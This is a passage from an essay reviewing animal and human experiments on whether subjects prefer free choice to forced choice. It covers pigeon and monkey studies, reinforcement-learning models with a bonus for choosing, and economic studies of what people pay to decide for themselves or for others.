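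Two of Goldsmith's hens also had a favourite position, and kept to the right-hand key of the free pair whatever its colour. In four of the test conditions the single key in the forced branch switched between two positions at random, so these hens could have their preferred position every time in the free branch but only half the time in the forced one. Varying colour and position only in the forced branch gives a biased bird a reason to prefer the free branch, though Goldsmith thought the variation removed the influence of such biases. One hen's results count against bias as the explanation. She favoured particular colours, but her preference for the free branch disappeared in the later conditions, when the colour of the forced key varied and her bias should have helped the free branch most. Goldsmith had also halved the number of sessions per condition by then, which may be why the preference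 disappeared.

Two older experiments are better evidence that favourite places don't fully explain the preference for choice. Catania and Sagvolden also fixed the odd key at a position where the bird had pecked fast. That key was the only one that worked in the forced branch and the only one that didn't work in the free branch. A bird that cared only about place should have switched to the forced branch, but the pigeons still preferred the free branch.

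In the second experiment, published in 2005, Catania, de Souza and Ono taught pigeons that a green key gave food after 20 seconds, a yellow key after 40, and a red key never. They then let the birds choose between a free branch with green and yellow keys and a forced branch with green and red ones. The birds pecked green, which was always in the middle, almost exclusively in both branches and got all of their food from it. Although their behavior and food were the same in both branches, they still tended to prefer the one with the yellow key. The experimenters compare them to a diner who always orders seafood but slightly prefers the restaurant that also serves meat.

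The yellow key does not give the pigeon more control over its food. The first peck on green after 20 seconds produces food, so a bird that wanted to eat at 40 seconds could wait and then peck green. If outcomes are defined by when the bird can eat, its empowerment is the same in both branches. Yellow adds to empowerment only if food earned on yellow counts as a different outcome from food earned on green.

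However, pecking the yellow key had been rewarded in training, so the birds may have liked the sight of it. Catania, de Souza and Ono checked that the pigeons were not avoiding red, by offering green alone against green with red, but this does not rule out an attraction to yellow. A branch with a green key and a yellow light that the pigeon could not peck would separate a liking for yellow from a liking for having a second option.

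Their evidence is also weaker than their statistics suggest. Ten of 12 shifts in preference across five pigeons were in the predicted direction, which would happen about 2% of the time if each shift were an independent coin toss. But a preference that fluctuates at random tends to fall after it has risen, and the experiment predicted alternating rises and falls, so the correct figure is about 4%.

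### Recent experience and poor alternatives

A pigeon may prefer the free branch because it differs from what the bird has experienced recently. In *Effects of Experience on Preference Between Forced and Free Choice*, Ono (2004) gave pigeons sessions in which both branches had one key, both had two, or the arrangement varied from session to session. When he then let them choose between the free and forced branches, their preferences moved rapidly towards whichever arrangement they had not met recently. The same shift occurred, more slowly, when the second stage gave a reward only half of the time. Ono concluded that recent experience affected preference more than whether the branch was free or forced.

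His finding could explain why birds used to a single key prefer two keys when first offered them. It is a less plausible explanation for a preference that lasts for weeks in birds that meet both branches every day, as Catania's pigeons did. But it means that a short test can produce a preference for or against choice, depending on what the animal did the week before.

Pigeons will also give up a choice if one option is bad enough. In *Escape from Freedom*, Hayes, Kapust and colleagues (1981) put two keys in the free branch, a red one that gave food at once and a green one that gave four seconds' access to food after a delay. The forced branch had only the green key. When red gave two seconds of food, the pigeons strongly preferred the free branch and always took red. As the experimenters cut red's food towards a quarter of a second, the birds began to choose green in the free branch and to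 prefer the forced branch. They still preferred the forced branch when it changed sides, and a further test found no sign that a second key was unpleasant in itself.

One explanation is that Hayes's pigeons avoided the free branch because they sometimes took the tiny immediate meal there, and so did better where only the larger one was on offer. The yellow key in the 2005 experiment posed no such risk, because it delivered the same food later and the birds almost never pecked it. If this is right, Hayes's pigeons had an instrumental reason to avoid the free branch, which outweighed any liking for choice. Their preference for the forced branch would have been stronger evidence against the idea that pigeons value choice if they had never taken red in the free one, since the extra option would then not have reduced the food they got.

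### Monkeys

In 1999, Suzuki ran a similar two-stage experiment with crab-eating macaques, varying the probability of reward for each option. Perdue, Evans and colleagues report in *Do monkeys choose to choose?* (2014) that Suzuki's monkeys, unlike Hayes's pigeons, did not switch to a branch that offered only the better option. The monkeys took the free-choice branch more often as the number of good options in it grew.

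This differs from findings in pigeons, whose preference does not reliably grow with the number of keys. If each key a bird can use counts as an outcome, each extra key adds to its empowerment, though by less each time, so a bird that wanted empowerment should want the third and fourth keys too. The macaques' behavior fit this prediction better, but the extra options were good ones and the odds of a reward varied, so the monkeys may have been seeking food rather than empowerment.

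Perdue and colleagues gave capuchins and rhesus monkeys sets of computer tasks to complete. At the start of each trial, a monkey chose whether to set the order of the tasks itself or have the computer set it. The tasks and their number were the same either way. With enough experience, all of the monkeys preferred to set the order when the computer's order was random. Some kept a weaker preference when the computer repeated an order that the monkey had chosen earlier. The comparison with a repeated order is better evidence that monkeys value choice itself, because a random order may put a disliked task first, while a repeated order at least reflects the monkey's own tastes. However, those tastes could have changed since, and choosing again would let the monkey act on the change.

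Washburn, Hopkins and Rumbaugh (1991), in *Perceived Control in Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta)*, used an earlier version of the menu, in which each choice led to five trials of one task. The monkeys did better on tasks they had chosen than on assigned ones. This is evidence that choosing affects performance, but a monkey could do better on a task it chose without caring whether it got to choose.

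### How many animals showed it

The samples are very small. The 1975, 1980 and 2005 pigeon experiments, Goldsmith's first experiment and the 2026 experiment together compared free and forced branches in 29 birds. Ten showed no lasting preference for the free branch: one pigeon in 2005, one hen, and eight of the 11 pigeons in 2026. The 2026 experiment was the largest of the five, and before it a reader could reasonably have thought that nearly all pigeons had the preference.

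Excluding some animals may have made the earlier evidence for a preference for choice look stronger than it was. Catania, de Souza and Ono left two more pigeons out of their main results, one because of equipment faults and one because it had an extreme preference for the left key. They report that both birds eventually behaved as predicted, but they also defend discarding animals whose behaviour has stopped responding to the conditions, much as a biologist discards a dead tissue sample. An animal that is indifferent to choice is hard to tell from one that has stopped responding, so this practice can remove evidence against the preference.

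Hunger, by contrast, may have weakened the preference for choice. The pigeons in the 2005 study weighed about 80% of what they would have weighed with unlimited food, and Catania and his co-authors suspect that the preference is stronger in well-fed animals. Hunger usually reduces contrafreeloading too, so well-fed pigeons might show a stronger preference for choice than any of these experiments found.

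### Why two sources of food are safer than one

Catania and Sagvolden suggest that evolution may have favoured animals that prefer free choice to forced choice. The simplest reason is that a second source of food protects an animal when the first fails. If each source fails independently with probability f, an animal with n sources goes hungry with probability fⁿ. When f is 20%, an animal with one source goes hungry 20% of the time and an animal with two only 4%. An animal that tends to choose places with two sources will therefore do better on average, even if it nearly always eats from the same one. That would explain why pigeons prefer a branch with a yellow key they never use.

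The argument also fits the finding that more keys don't reliably strengthen the preference. In this example, a second source cuts the risk by 16 percentage points, a third by 3.2 and a fourth by 0.64. The insurance value of each added source therefore falls much faster than the empowerment it adds.

In the experiments, though, a second key provides no insurance, because both keys depend on the same feeder and fail together if it jams. The pigeons cannot be expected to know this, so the argument can still explain their preference. It does not show whether evolution gave them a liking for alternatives as such or only for the sight of several things worth pecking, since either would have kept their ancestors fed.

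## People who choose to choose when it pays no more

People, like pigeons, sometimes prefer an option because it comes with a second one they do not need. In *The lure of choice*, Bown, Read and Summers (2002) asked volunteers to choose either a single item or a pair from which they would then pick one. People chose any given item more often when it was part of a pair than when it was offered alone. Savage (2024) reports in *Replicating the "lure of choice" phenomenon* that the items included nightclubs, savings accounts and casino spinners, and that the effect appeared even when the extra item was plainly worse, such as a spinner with the same chance of winning but a smaller prize.

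Bown and colleagues also used a version of the Monty Hall problem. A prize is behind one of four doors. The player picks a door, the host opens another door that he knows is empty, and the player can stay with her door or switch to either of the other two. The prize is behind her first door with probability 1/4 and behind each of the other two with probability 3/8. More players switched when they could first decide to switch and then pick between the other two doors than when they had to name a new door straight away, although the odds were the same. *Is the lure of choice reflected in market prices?* (Siddiqi, 2009) found that when players of this game showed this bias, market prices reflected it too, so trading alone did not remove it.

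Bown and colleagues attribute the effect to a rule of thumb that favours choice, which is reliable in nature but less so among goods that marketers have arranged. Bown (2006) reported ten experiments with 2,426 participants in a doctoral thesis, also titled *The lure of choice*, and called the effect moderate but robust. Nobody had directly replicated the effect by early 2024, when, according to Savage, a team registered a plan to do so with about 1,000 people. Most of the scenarios involved a single hypothetical decision, and someone who does not yet know which nightclub she prefers has a practical reason to take the pair of clubs. That reason is weaker when people decide repeatedly and have already learned what each option pays.

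### Choosing when the reward is certain

Munuera and colleagues had 58 subjects choose between a coloured square that led to a free choice of two pictures and one that led to a forced picture. Only one block had equal rewards for every picture. In another, the forced picture and the better free picture each brought a reward 75% of the time, and the other free picture 25%. In a third, the forced picture and the better free picture always brought a reward, and the other free picture never did. In these last two blocks, subjects who picked the better free picture could expect the same reward in either branch, but careless subjects would do worse in the free branch.

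Subjects chose the free square on 62% of test trials when the best pictures paid off 75% of the time and on 66% when the reward was certain, close to the 65% in the block with equal pay. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. When the reward was certain, subjects received it on 98.9% of free trials and on every forced trial, so choosing slightly reduced their rewards.

Several other explanations for the preference for choosing don't apply when one picture always gives a reward. Subjects trained on both branches before each block and settled on the always-rewarded picture within about a dozen trials. After that, they had nothing to be curious about and no better picture to find, yet their preference for choosing held steady to the end of the block. It was also present from the first test trials, although subjects had never decided between the squares during training. When every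 picture gave a reward half of the time, the preference started lower and then grew, the opposite of what would be expected if curiosity drove it.

Jiwa, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Choosing increases the value of non-instrumental information*, found that people put a higher value on learning the result of a lottery if they had chosen the lottery themselves. This curiosity could add to the appeal of the free-choice branch when its result is uncertain, but not when the reward is guaranteed, because then there is nothing to learn.

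Relief after a hard decision cannot explain the result either, since it isn't hard to decide between a picture that always pays and one that never does. Small samples cannot make the free branch look better than it is, because no estimate of its better picture can exceed a certain reward, and the forced picture pays the same. The block with certain reward also deals with the favourite positions that complicated the pigeon experiments. A subject who likes one picture more can choose it when both pay equally, but when only one pays, she has to take that one whether or not she likes it. The pictures also swapped sides from trial to trial, so the free branch did not let her keep to a favourite key.

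None of this rules out the possibility that people prefer choice because they learned its value over a lifetime of choosing, or because they like small challenges. In the free branch, the subject has to remember which picture brings rewards, while in the forced branch she only has to press under a marker. Her mistakes also had little effect on her earnings. Munuera and colleagues promised 30 euros, plus 10 for doing every trial correctly, and paid everyone 40. The rewards on the screen were pictures of a euro sign that were never converted into cash. The researchers acknowledge that a direct payment for each reward, if large enough, would probably abolish the preference in most people.

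### How much reward people give up

To measure how much subjects valued choosing, Munuera and colleagues kept the reward probabilities of the two free pictures at 75% and 25% and raised that of the forced picture for 36 new subjects. When the forced picture was also rewarded 75% of the time, subjects took the free square on 68% of trials. They took the free square on 49% of trials when the forced picture was rewarded 85% of the time, and on 39% when it was rewarded 95% of the time. A curve fitted to these figures puts the point of indifference at a forced reward probability of 88%, so the average subject was willing to give up about 13 rewards in every 100 trials in order to choose.

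The subjects had not simply misjudged the odds. After each block they estimated how often each picture paid, and they were about equally accurate for the free and the forced ones. This agrees with what Klusowski and colleagues found about the illusion of control. Subjects did underestimate the differences between payoffs, at about three quarters of their true size, as people often do when they estimate probabilities. A gap of 13 points would have looked like about 10, so by their own estimates they gave up slightly less to choose than the raw figures suggest.

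Even when the forced picture gave a reward 95% of the time, 32 of the 36 subjects took the free square at least once. Munuera and colleagues interpret this as a persistent desire for choice, but a few free trials in a block of 40 or more could also be mistakes, or checks that nothing had changed. The subjects were also giving up euro signs, so experiments in which people pay real money to decide for themselves are better evidence of how much they would give up.

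### A bonus for free choices

Munuera and colleagues explained the differences between individuals with a reinforcement-learning model, which estimates the value of each option from experience. After each trial, the model moves its estimate Q for the selected picture part of the way towards what the subject received:

Q ← Q + α(r + ρ − Q).

Here r is 1 for a reward and 0 for none, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the subject learns. The model adds a fixed bonus ρ after every free pick, rewarded or not, but not after a forced one. With enough practice, a picture that gives a reward with probability P comes to be worth P + ρ if picked freely and P if forced.

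The model then values each square by the pictures behind it. A simple learner values the free square by its better picture. A more cautious one gives some weight to the worse picture, as though she might end up with it. If β is the weight on the better picture, and the pictures pay with probabilities P and 1 − P, as in the first experiment, the free square is worth

βP + (1 − β)(1 − P) + ρ,

while the forced square is worth P. The free square is therefore the more valuable of the two when

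ρ > (1 − β)(2P − 1).

Suppose a cautious subject has a β of 0.8 and a bonus of 0.15. The right-hand side is 0 when every picture pays half of the time and 0.1 when the better picture pays 75% of the time, so she prefers to choose in both cases. When reward is certain, it rises to 0.2, and she prefers the forced square. The free branch now contains a picture that never pays, which deters her even though she avoids that picture almost every time she is in the branch.

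About 28% of the subjects (16 of 58) fitted this description better than the simpler one. As the gap between the two free pictures widened, their preference for choosing fell while that of the others rose, so the average stayed at about 64%. For 14 of these 16 cautious subjects, the best model also included a bonus for choosing. It did so for 33 of the 41 subjects who took the free square more often than not. Without the bonus, neither caution nor optimism about the better picture could explain their choices at every level of reward.

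The bonus measures how much subjects value choosing but does not explain why they value it. Munuera and colleagues estimated it from the choices it is meant to explain, so it would be positive whether people want control, enjoy the task or have learned to associate choosing with good results. They found that a model with the bonus fitted better than one with a fixed bias towards the free square, which suggests that choosing changes how much subjects value the pictures. They also concede that their model would be hard to distinguish from one in which people learn at different speeds from good and bad surprises.

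If choosing added a fixed bonus to an outcome's value, it would add as much to a failure as to a success. Mittelstädt, Mackenzie and Leuthold (2024), in *The influence of reward and loss outcomes after free- and forced-tasks*, found evidence that rewards may count for more after a free choice. Participants sorted letters or coloured dots and chose the task themselves on half of the trials. Correct answers earned points only some of the time, at random. After a task they had chosen, participants switched to the other one 23.7% of the time if they had won nothing and 16.4% if they had won points. After a task the computer had set, winning made almost no difference (29.8% against 29.0%). The pattern recurred in a second experiment with rewards, but not when participants lost points instead of winning them, or when the experimenters separated choosing a task from doing it.

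Participants also left a task more readily when the computer had set it than when they had chosen it. Mittelstädt and colleagues take this to show that people value tasks they have chosen. But a person who is free to choose will usually pick the task she likes, and the computer will set her the other one about half the time. She has good reason to leave that one even if she doesn't care who chose it.

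### When the screen changes the picture

A third experiment by Munuera and colleagues varied how much the subject's press controlled what happened next. Every picture had a 75% chance of reward, so no press could affect that chance. In some blocks, the computer swapped the picture the subject had selected for the other one with probability 0.15 or 0.30. It did this equally often in both branches so that swaps would not put subjects off one branch more than the other. The same 36 subjects did this experiment before the price experiment. Munuera and colleagues told them in writing that the computer was working properly.

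In the forced branch, the computer now picked one of two pictures at random, so that branch offered as much variety as the free one. When there were no swaps, subjects still took the free square on 69% of trials, compared with 68% in the price experiment, where the forced picture was always the same. A desire for variety alone would not explain this preference.

The swaps reduce control, like the faulty wiring that lights the wrong lamp. If the outcome is the picture that ends up selected, and the computer swaps the participant's choice with probability p, the free branch has an empowerment of 1 − H(p) bits. This is 1 bit with no swaps, 0.39 bits when p is 0.15 and 0.12 bits when p is 0.30. The forced branch always has 0 bits.

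Suppose the bonus for choosing is proportional to empowerment. In the model, the log-odds of taking the free square are proportional to the difference in value between the squares. A preference of 69% means log-odds of ln(0.69/0.31), or 0.80. If the bonus shrinks to 0.39 of its size, the log-odds fall to 0.31, a preference of 58%. If it shrinks to 0.12, they fall to about 0.1, a preference of 52%. Subjects' actual preference fell by only 2.4 and 5.4 points, respectively.

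| Probability of a swap | Empowerment of the free branch | Preference if the bonus is proportional | Preference observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 69% | 69% |
| 0.15 | 0.39 bits | 58% | 67% |
| 0.30 | 0.12 bits | 52% | 64% |

The observed decline was not significant and was much shallower than a proportional bonus predicts, but 36 subjects are too few to tell whether the bonus is proportional. If the trend is in log-odds, as is usual for this kind of analysis, its 95% interval runs from a fall of about 1.3 to a rise of 0.4 between no swaps and the highest rate of swaps. A proportional bonus would produce a fall of about 0.7, well inside that range. The calculation also treats the subjects as one average person, although their preferences varied widely. The block without swaps always came first, so practice or fatigue could have masked part of an effect.

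A subject who simply picks the branch with more empowerment, however small the difference, would behave the same way in all three blocks. The free branch has 1, 0.39 or 0.12 bits, depending on the block, and the forced branch has none. Occasional mistakes would make her preference less than complete, but the swaps in these blocks would not weaken it. To test this rule, an experimenter could raise the probability of a swap to one half, where both branches have 0 bits and the preference should vanish. Alternatively, the experimenter could give the forced branch another kind of control, such as a choice of background colour, and see whether subjects switched to it once it had more bits than the free branch.

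The numbers in the table also hold only for a subject who cares about the picture the computer finally selects. After each press, a light red mark appeared above the picture she had selected, and a quarter of a second later it jumped to the other picture if the computer made a swap. Her press always decided where the mark first appeared, so if that counts as an outcome, the free branch had 1 bit in every block, and even a proportional bonus predicts no decline. If only the reward counts, the free branch had 0 bits in every block, and empowerment could not explain why anyone preferred it.

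More frequent swaps made subjects who had just been in the forced branch less likely to go back to choosing, but did not change how likely subjects were to choose again after a free choice. Munuera and colleagues think that reduced control makes choosing less attractive, as one would expect if the preference came from a wish for control. A strong tendency to repeat the previous square may have hidden this effect in the overall figures.

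Swaps also affected how subjects picked between the two free pictures. When the computer left their selection alone, the odds that they would repeat it were about three times higher after a reward than after none. When the computer swapped it, they tended to repeat their original pick whether or not they had been rewarded. Munuera and colleagues see this as an attempt to hold on to control by ignoring results that came from the computer. A simpler reading is that subjects learned little about their original pick from the other picture's result, so they tried their pick again. They could have used that result to learn about the other picture, but their failure to do so could be a lapse of attention or memory as easily as a defence of control.

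### Enjoyment, distraction and lack of interest

In *Choosing to choose or not* (Shoval, Karsh and Eitam, 2022), participants opened one of two boxes on a screen on each trial to win points. In one block of 50 trials they chose the box, and in the other they had to open the box that the computer had marked. The points came in the same order whatever they did. Participants then said who should choose in a further block, which never took place. In the two experiments that used exactly this design, 83% of 163 participants wanted to choose for themselves.

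Participants also rated their enjoyment of each block from 1 to 9. In the larger experiment they rated choosing 6.5 and the computer's picks 5.0, and in the smaller one 6.7 and 4.3. Their guesses at how many points they had won did not differ reliably between the blocks. The more participants had enjoyed choosing, relative to the other block, the more likely they were to ask to choose again, while their guesses about points barely predicted this. In the larger experiment, the probability of wanting to choose was 18 percentage points higher with an enjoyment gap of 2.5 rating points than with a gap of half a point. This counts against the idea that people choose because they expect to win more points. It is weaker evidence that enjoyment causes the preference, since Shoval and colleagues measured enjoyment but did not manipulate it, and anything that made a block attractive would tend to raise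 both.

After the first block, participants who had chosen rated their sense of control about as low as those who had followed the computer (4.8 against 4.4 in the larger experiment). A difference appeared only once they had tried both, and Shoval and colleagues suspect that by then some participants were guessing what the experimenters wanted to hear. So if people like choosing because it gives them control, they do not seem to be aware of having more of it.

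The 83% figure also depends on how the experimenters asked the question. In another experiment, 44 participants decided on every trial whether to pick a box or let the computer pick, and they picked for themselves 78% of the time. It made no difference whether handing over the decision meant clicking a button or waiting, so they were not just avoiding idleness. At the end, Shoval and colleagues asked who should choose in 20 more rounds and allowed participants to say that they did not mind. Seventeen did not mind, 23 wanted to choose and four wanted the computer to choose, so only about half asked for a choice. The 17 who did not mind had still chosen for themselves on 69% of the earlier trials.

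To test whether people like choosing because their choices have turned out well over a lifetime, Shoval and colleagues described the task to 254 people who had never tried it, and 72% wanted to choose. Among those who believed the task would really take place, 73% did, compared with 83% of people who had just done it. Shoval and colleagues argue that 50 more choices could hardly change a preference built up over years, so the extra ten points must come from the act of choosing. But doing the task may instead have reminded people of a liking they already had. Some of the gap could also arise because most of the people who only read about the task took part online, for a chance of a prize.

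Distraction weakened the preference. In a further experiment, participants had to remember how many points they had won on the previous trial, and 66% wanted to choose, compared with 83% in an experiment without this distraction. Everyone in the further experiment was distracted, so the comparison is between experiments. Participants rated choosing no more enjoyable than letting the computer pick (6.7 against 7.0), yet most still wanted to choose, which counts against the view that enjoyment is the whole explanation. When participants had to choose boxes as randomly as they could, only 45% wanted to go on choosing. Shoval and colleagues infer that choosing appeals to people only when they are following their own preferences, but random choosing also made the memory task harder, and participants may have wanted a rest.

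They tested the same idea without the distraction, in a task where each box contained a number for participants to check against a sum. Nobody had any reason to care which number came up, and 11 of 21 participants wanted to choose, about what chance would give. Choosing a box gave participants the same 1 bit of control over which box opened as in the experiments with points, so a desire for empowerment over boxes should have produced the same preference. But the experiment was too small to rule out a preference, because the 95% interval for the share who wanted to choose runs from 29% to 76%.

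## What people pay to decide for themselves

Shoval and colleagues' participants gave up nothing by asking to choose, and Munuera's subjects gave up only pictures of money. Economists have tried to measure how much real money people will pay to decide for themselves. This is difficult because people who decide for themselves usually get other benefits too, and may be paying for those. *Intrinsic Preferences for Autonomy* (Freundt, Herz and Kopp, 2023) cites a YouGov poll in which 61% of people who had voted for Britain to leave the European Union thought that significant damage to the economy was a price worth paying. Some of these voters may have valued self-government for its own sake, but others may have expected better laws in return.

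Economists have suggested that a taste for independence explains some of the differences in pay between the self-employed and other workers. But they infer this taste from the part of the differences that their other explanations don't account for, and that part can also come from a factor they measured badly or left out.

### Earnings given up to keep control

In a 2014 laboratory experiment, the economists Bartling, Fehr and Herz measured how much money people would give up to keep a decision right, in this case the right to set the effort in a project. Keeping the right led to one lottery over money and delegating it led to another, so the experimenters could compare what the two lotteries were worth. Suppose a manager is indifferent between keeping a decision and delegating it, but would sell the lottery she gets by keeping it for £5 and the one she gets by delegating it for £6. She then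 values the right itself at £1. Part of that £1 may reflect a liking for power, because her decision also affects other people's earnings.

Owens, Grossman and Fackler, also in 2014, studied control over one's own payoff and used the term "control premium" for the earnings people give up to keep it. Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017) studied people's tendency to delegate too little when they stand to gain or lose money. These measures depend on what people believe about their own ability. Suppose someone can bet £10 on her own answer to a question or on a stranger's, and she is right 60% of the time and the stranger 70%. Betting on herself costs her £1 on average. But if she believes she is right 80% of the time, she doesn't know she is giving up money. An experimenter therefore has to measure her beliefs, and any error in that measurement becomes an error in the estimated price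 of control.

### Making the options equally good

In *Choosing (not) to choose*, Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026) first find two options between which a person is indifferent, then ask what she would pay to pick one herself instead of having a stranger pick for her. Because she is indifferent, her beliefs about which option the stranger would pick should not affect her answer.

Suppose she values the options at V(A) and V(B), expects the stranger to pick A with probability π, and attaches a value d to deciding for herself, apart from what she gets by it. Deciding at a price p is then worth

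max{V(A), V(B)} + d − p,

and leaving the decision to the stranger is worth

πV(A) + (1 − π)V(B).

If A is worth 1,400 points to her and B 1,000, and she thinks the stranger is equally likely to pick either, letting him choose is worth 1,200. She would pay up to 200 points to decide even if d were 0. If both options are worth 1,350, letting him choose is worth 1,350 whatever he does, and she should pay only when d is greater than p. Her opinion of his competence or goodwill no longer matters, and neither does any dislike of unknown odds, because she does not mind which option she gets.

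The method measures only the difference between deciding and delegating. Freundt and colleagues point out that a positive d could therefore mean that she enjoys deciding or that she dislikes having someone decide for her.

To find the two options, they gave each participant ten choices between lotteries. Lottery A always paid 600 points with probability 25% and 1,600 with probability 75%. Lottery B paid either 600 points or X points with equal probability, where X ranged from 1,890 to 2,840. Someone who cares only about the average is indifferent when X is 2,100, because both lotteries then average 1,350 points. Someone who dislikes risk needs a higher X. In most rounds a program selected the X that would reveal most about the participant's indifference point and about how consistently she chose. It assumed that she would pick A with probability

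1 / (1 + e^(−μ[U(A) − U(B)])),

where U is the value of a lottery to her. A large μ means that she nearly always takes the lottery she values more, and a μ close to 0 means that she picks almost at random.

The participant then saw A beside the version of B that she should have liked equally well. In ten more decisions, she could choose between them herself at a stated price or leave the choice to another participant, who received a fixed fee whatever he chose. Prices ran up to 600 points, and some were negative, which meant she received a bonus for choosing herself. A participant who turned down a 100-point bonus to delegate was in effect paying 100 points not to choose.

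Of 1,422 online participants, 53.8% would pay to choose, 19.1% would pay nothing either way, and 27.1% would pay to delegate. Those who would pay to choose valued it at 184 points on average, about 14% of the lottery's expected value. Those who would pay to delegate gave up an average of 119 points, or 9%. Across all participants, the average was 67 points in favour of choosing, or 5%. The median was only 12 points, less than 1%, so much of the average comes from a minority with a strong preference.

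These shares leave out 370 people, about a fifth of the original 1,792, whose choices between the lotteries did not reveal an indifference point. The sums were also tiny. Ten points were worth less than a penny, so the average price of deciding was under 7p. Freundt and colleagues repeated the experiment with 123 students in a laboratory, where 1,000 points were worth five Swiss francs. The students' average price was 43 points, or about 22 centimes, and the median student would pay nothing. People may pay such small sums for a mild preference that they would give up if it cost them a day's wages.

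If some participants did not value the lotteries equally, they had an ordinary reason to pay. But for the half of the sample who chose most consistently, the estimated X was about 13 points away from the true indifference point on average. That error changes the average payoff of B by 6.5 points. Picking the better lottery instead of leaving the choice to a stranger who picks at random is worth half of that, or about 3 points, and these people would pay 76. Freundt and colleagues, allowing for attitudes to risk, calculate that the remaining practical benefit of choosing is about 1% of the lottery's value for reasonably consistent participants.

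Of the 743 participants who kept the decision and then had to pick, 49.3% took A and 50.7% took B. This even split is weak evidence of indifference, because it would also occur if half of them strongly preferred A and half strongly preferred B. Stronger evidence is that people with a higher X were no more likely to take B. If the program had overestimated what some participants needed, their X would have been too high, and they should have taken B more often.

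### People who pay not to choose

The minority who paid to delegate may have wanted to avoid blaming themselves if the lottery they picked turned out badly. Carelessness does not explain their choice, because 22% of the most consistent participants still paid to delegate. They also could not have expected the stranger to choose better, because neither lottery was better.

Some may have wanted the outcome to be random. Agranov and Ortoleva found in 2017 that 29% of their subjects would pay for a chance device to choose between lotteries for them, which is close to the 27.1% here. But a person who wants a random pick can make one in her head for free, although people may not be good at this. How consistently subjects chose gives the idea some support. Someone who likes to randomize would give varying answers near her indifference point, and the program would class her as moderately consistent.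 In that group 34% paid to delegate, compared with 22% of the most consistent. Freundt and colleagues conclude that their experiment cannot separate a wish to randomize from an aversion to choosing.

In *The Value of Choice* (Grüner and Rohde, 2022), a large sample of Germans chose among three lotteries with real payoffs. In the main treatment, they could keep a preselected lottery or choose between the other two. They showed a bias towards the preselected lottery, and their average willingness to pay for the extra choice was negative. People who like choosing should have leaned towards the pair, as Bown's volunteers did when one nightclub was paired with another.

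Participants had reasons to avoid the pair besides a dislike of choosing, since a preselected lottery may look like a recommendation and the pair requires a second decision. They also kept control of the main decision either way, because nobody would pick for them if they turned down the pair. The result is therefore evidence against a general liking for more options, but not against a dislike of letting others decide.

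Feldhaus and colleagues estimate the value of choice at 8.9% of the money participants started with, based on an online experiment with real payoffs. This isn't directly comparable with Freundt and colleagues' 5%, which is a share of a lottery's expected payoff. Feldhaus and colleagues define the value of choice as the utility people lose when their choice is constrained, so their measure may also include resentment of the constraint itself. They think that policies restricting what people may do can make people worse off even when nobody's outcome changes. Resentment is as relevant to the effect of such policies as any pleasure in choosing.

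### Delegating to a coin

One way to test whether people dislike interference is to change who decides when they don't. Freundt and colleagues ran their experiment again with 195 people who could delegate to a coin toss instead of a stranger. If empowerment is measured by the participant's control over which lottery she gets, deciding gives her 1 bit and delegating gives her 0 bits, whether to a person or a coin. Someone who wanted empowerment should therefore pay the same to decide in both versions. Someone who disliked interference should pay less to keep the decision from a coin, which has no wishes to impose on her.

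When a coin rather than another person would otherwise decide, the average price people would pay to choose for themselves fell from 67 points to 33. The share who would pay to choose fell from 53.8% to 46.7%, and 31.3% would pay to have the coin choose. Among the 97 most consistent participants, the average was 15 points, which was not significantly different from 0, compared with 76 points among the most consistent participants who could delegate to a person. If that last comparison holds up, the most consistent participants paid mostly to keep someone else from deciding.

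The two groups may have differed in other ways, because the experimenters ran the coin version in 2023, a year and a half after the main experiment, and excluded Americans from it. The 95% interval for the average price in the coin version runs from about 9 to 56 points, too wide to estimate precisely how much of the value is left. Participants also knew the coin's odds but not the stranger's, though this should not matter to someone who is indifferent between the lotteries.

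It is also unclear whether leaving a decision to a coin means giving it up. A person who flips a coin to choose a restaurant has arguably decided for herself how to choose. If participants saw the coin this way, they kept their autonomy in both branches, and the small price doesn't show that they care little about autonomy. On the other hand, some of the remaining 33 points may reflect a dislike of randomness. The economist Mark Machina pointed out in 1985 that a person could be averse to randomising between options she likes equally, and Freundt and colleagues say their data fit such an aversion better than a preference for randomising.

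On average, people paid to avoid having a stranger pick for them in the main experiment, but did not pay to avoid the preselected lottery in Grüner and Rohde's study. Both leave the participant with something she did not pick from the pair, but only the stranger picks from the pair on her behalf. Dislike of interference explains both results, though the studies differ in so many other ways that the comparison is only suggestive. A direct test would offer the same participants a single lottery with nobody picking, a pair from which a stranger picks, and a pair from which they pick themselves, with all the lotteries equally good. People who wanted control for its own sake would pay to avoid the first two, while people who only disliked interference would pay to avoid just the stranger.

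### Paying for power over others

Economists also ask whether people keep decisions for themselves because they want power. Neri and Rommeswinkel distinguished freedom, power and interference in a 2016 paper, and Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux studied why people value decision rights in 2020. A desire for power cannot explain the price people put on deciding in Freundt and colleagues' main experiment, because the participant's decision affected only her own earnings and the stranger received the same fee whatever happened. It could explain part of the value people placed on deciding in Bartling and colleagues' experiment, where the decision affected several people.

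Gomez-Martinez and Herz (2025), in *Who wants Power?*, measured the wish for power separately by having each participant divide money between two strangers, with no effect on her own earnings. One division gave each stranger 2,000 points, and the other gave one stranger 3,000 and the second stranger an amount that varied from 110 to 2,410. After finding two divisions that she considered equally good, the experimenters asked what she would pay to pick between them for two new strangers instead of leaving the pick to someone else. Paying could not get her a result she thought fairer, and it could not bring her status because nobody was watching.

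Of 1,514 participants in six countries, 41.4% would pay to make the decision themselves, on average 8.2% of their endowment. Another 18.8% would pay 4.7% to avoid making it.

| Decision, and who makes it otherwise | Would pay to decide | Would pay nothing either way | Would pay not to decide | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own lottery, a stranger (online) | 53.8% | 19.1% | 27.1% | 67 points (5% of the lottery's value) |
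| Own lottery, a stranger (laboratory) | 45.5% | 31.7% | 22.8% | 43 points (3%) |
| Own lottery, a coin (online) | 46.7% | 22.1% | 31.3% | 33 points (2%) |
| Other people's earnings, a stranger (online) | 41.4% | 39.8% | 18.8% | 2.5% of endowment |

Choosing between two ways of dividing other people's money gives a person 1 bit of empowerment, the same as choosing between two lotteries of her own. Empowerment does not depend on what is being decided, so a taste for it could produce both results. But it would not explain why people with a stronger taste for power put less weight on equality when dividing the money, viewed authoritarian government more favourably, scored higher on a questionnaire about whether some groups should dominate others, and held more conservative social and economic views. These associations remained after controlling for personality and, in the case of political views,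 also for attitudes to equality. Such people's willingness to pay to decide for others seems to come at least partly from a wish to be above them, which a measure of control in bits does not capture.

### Who pays, and where

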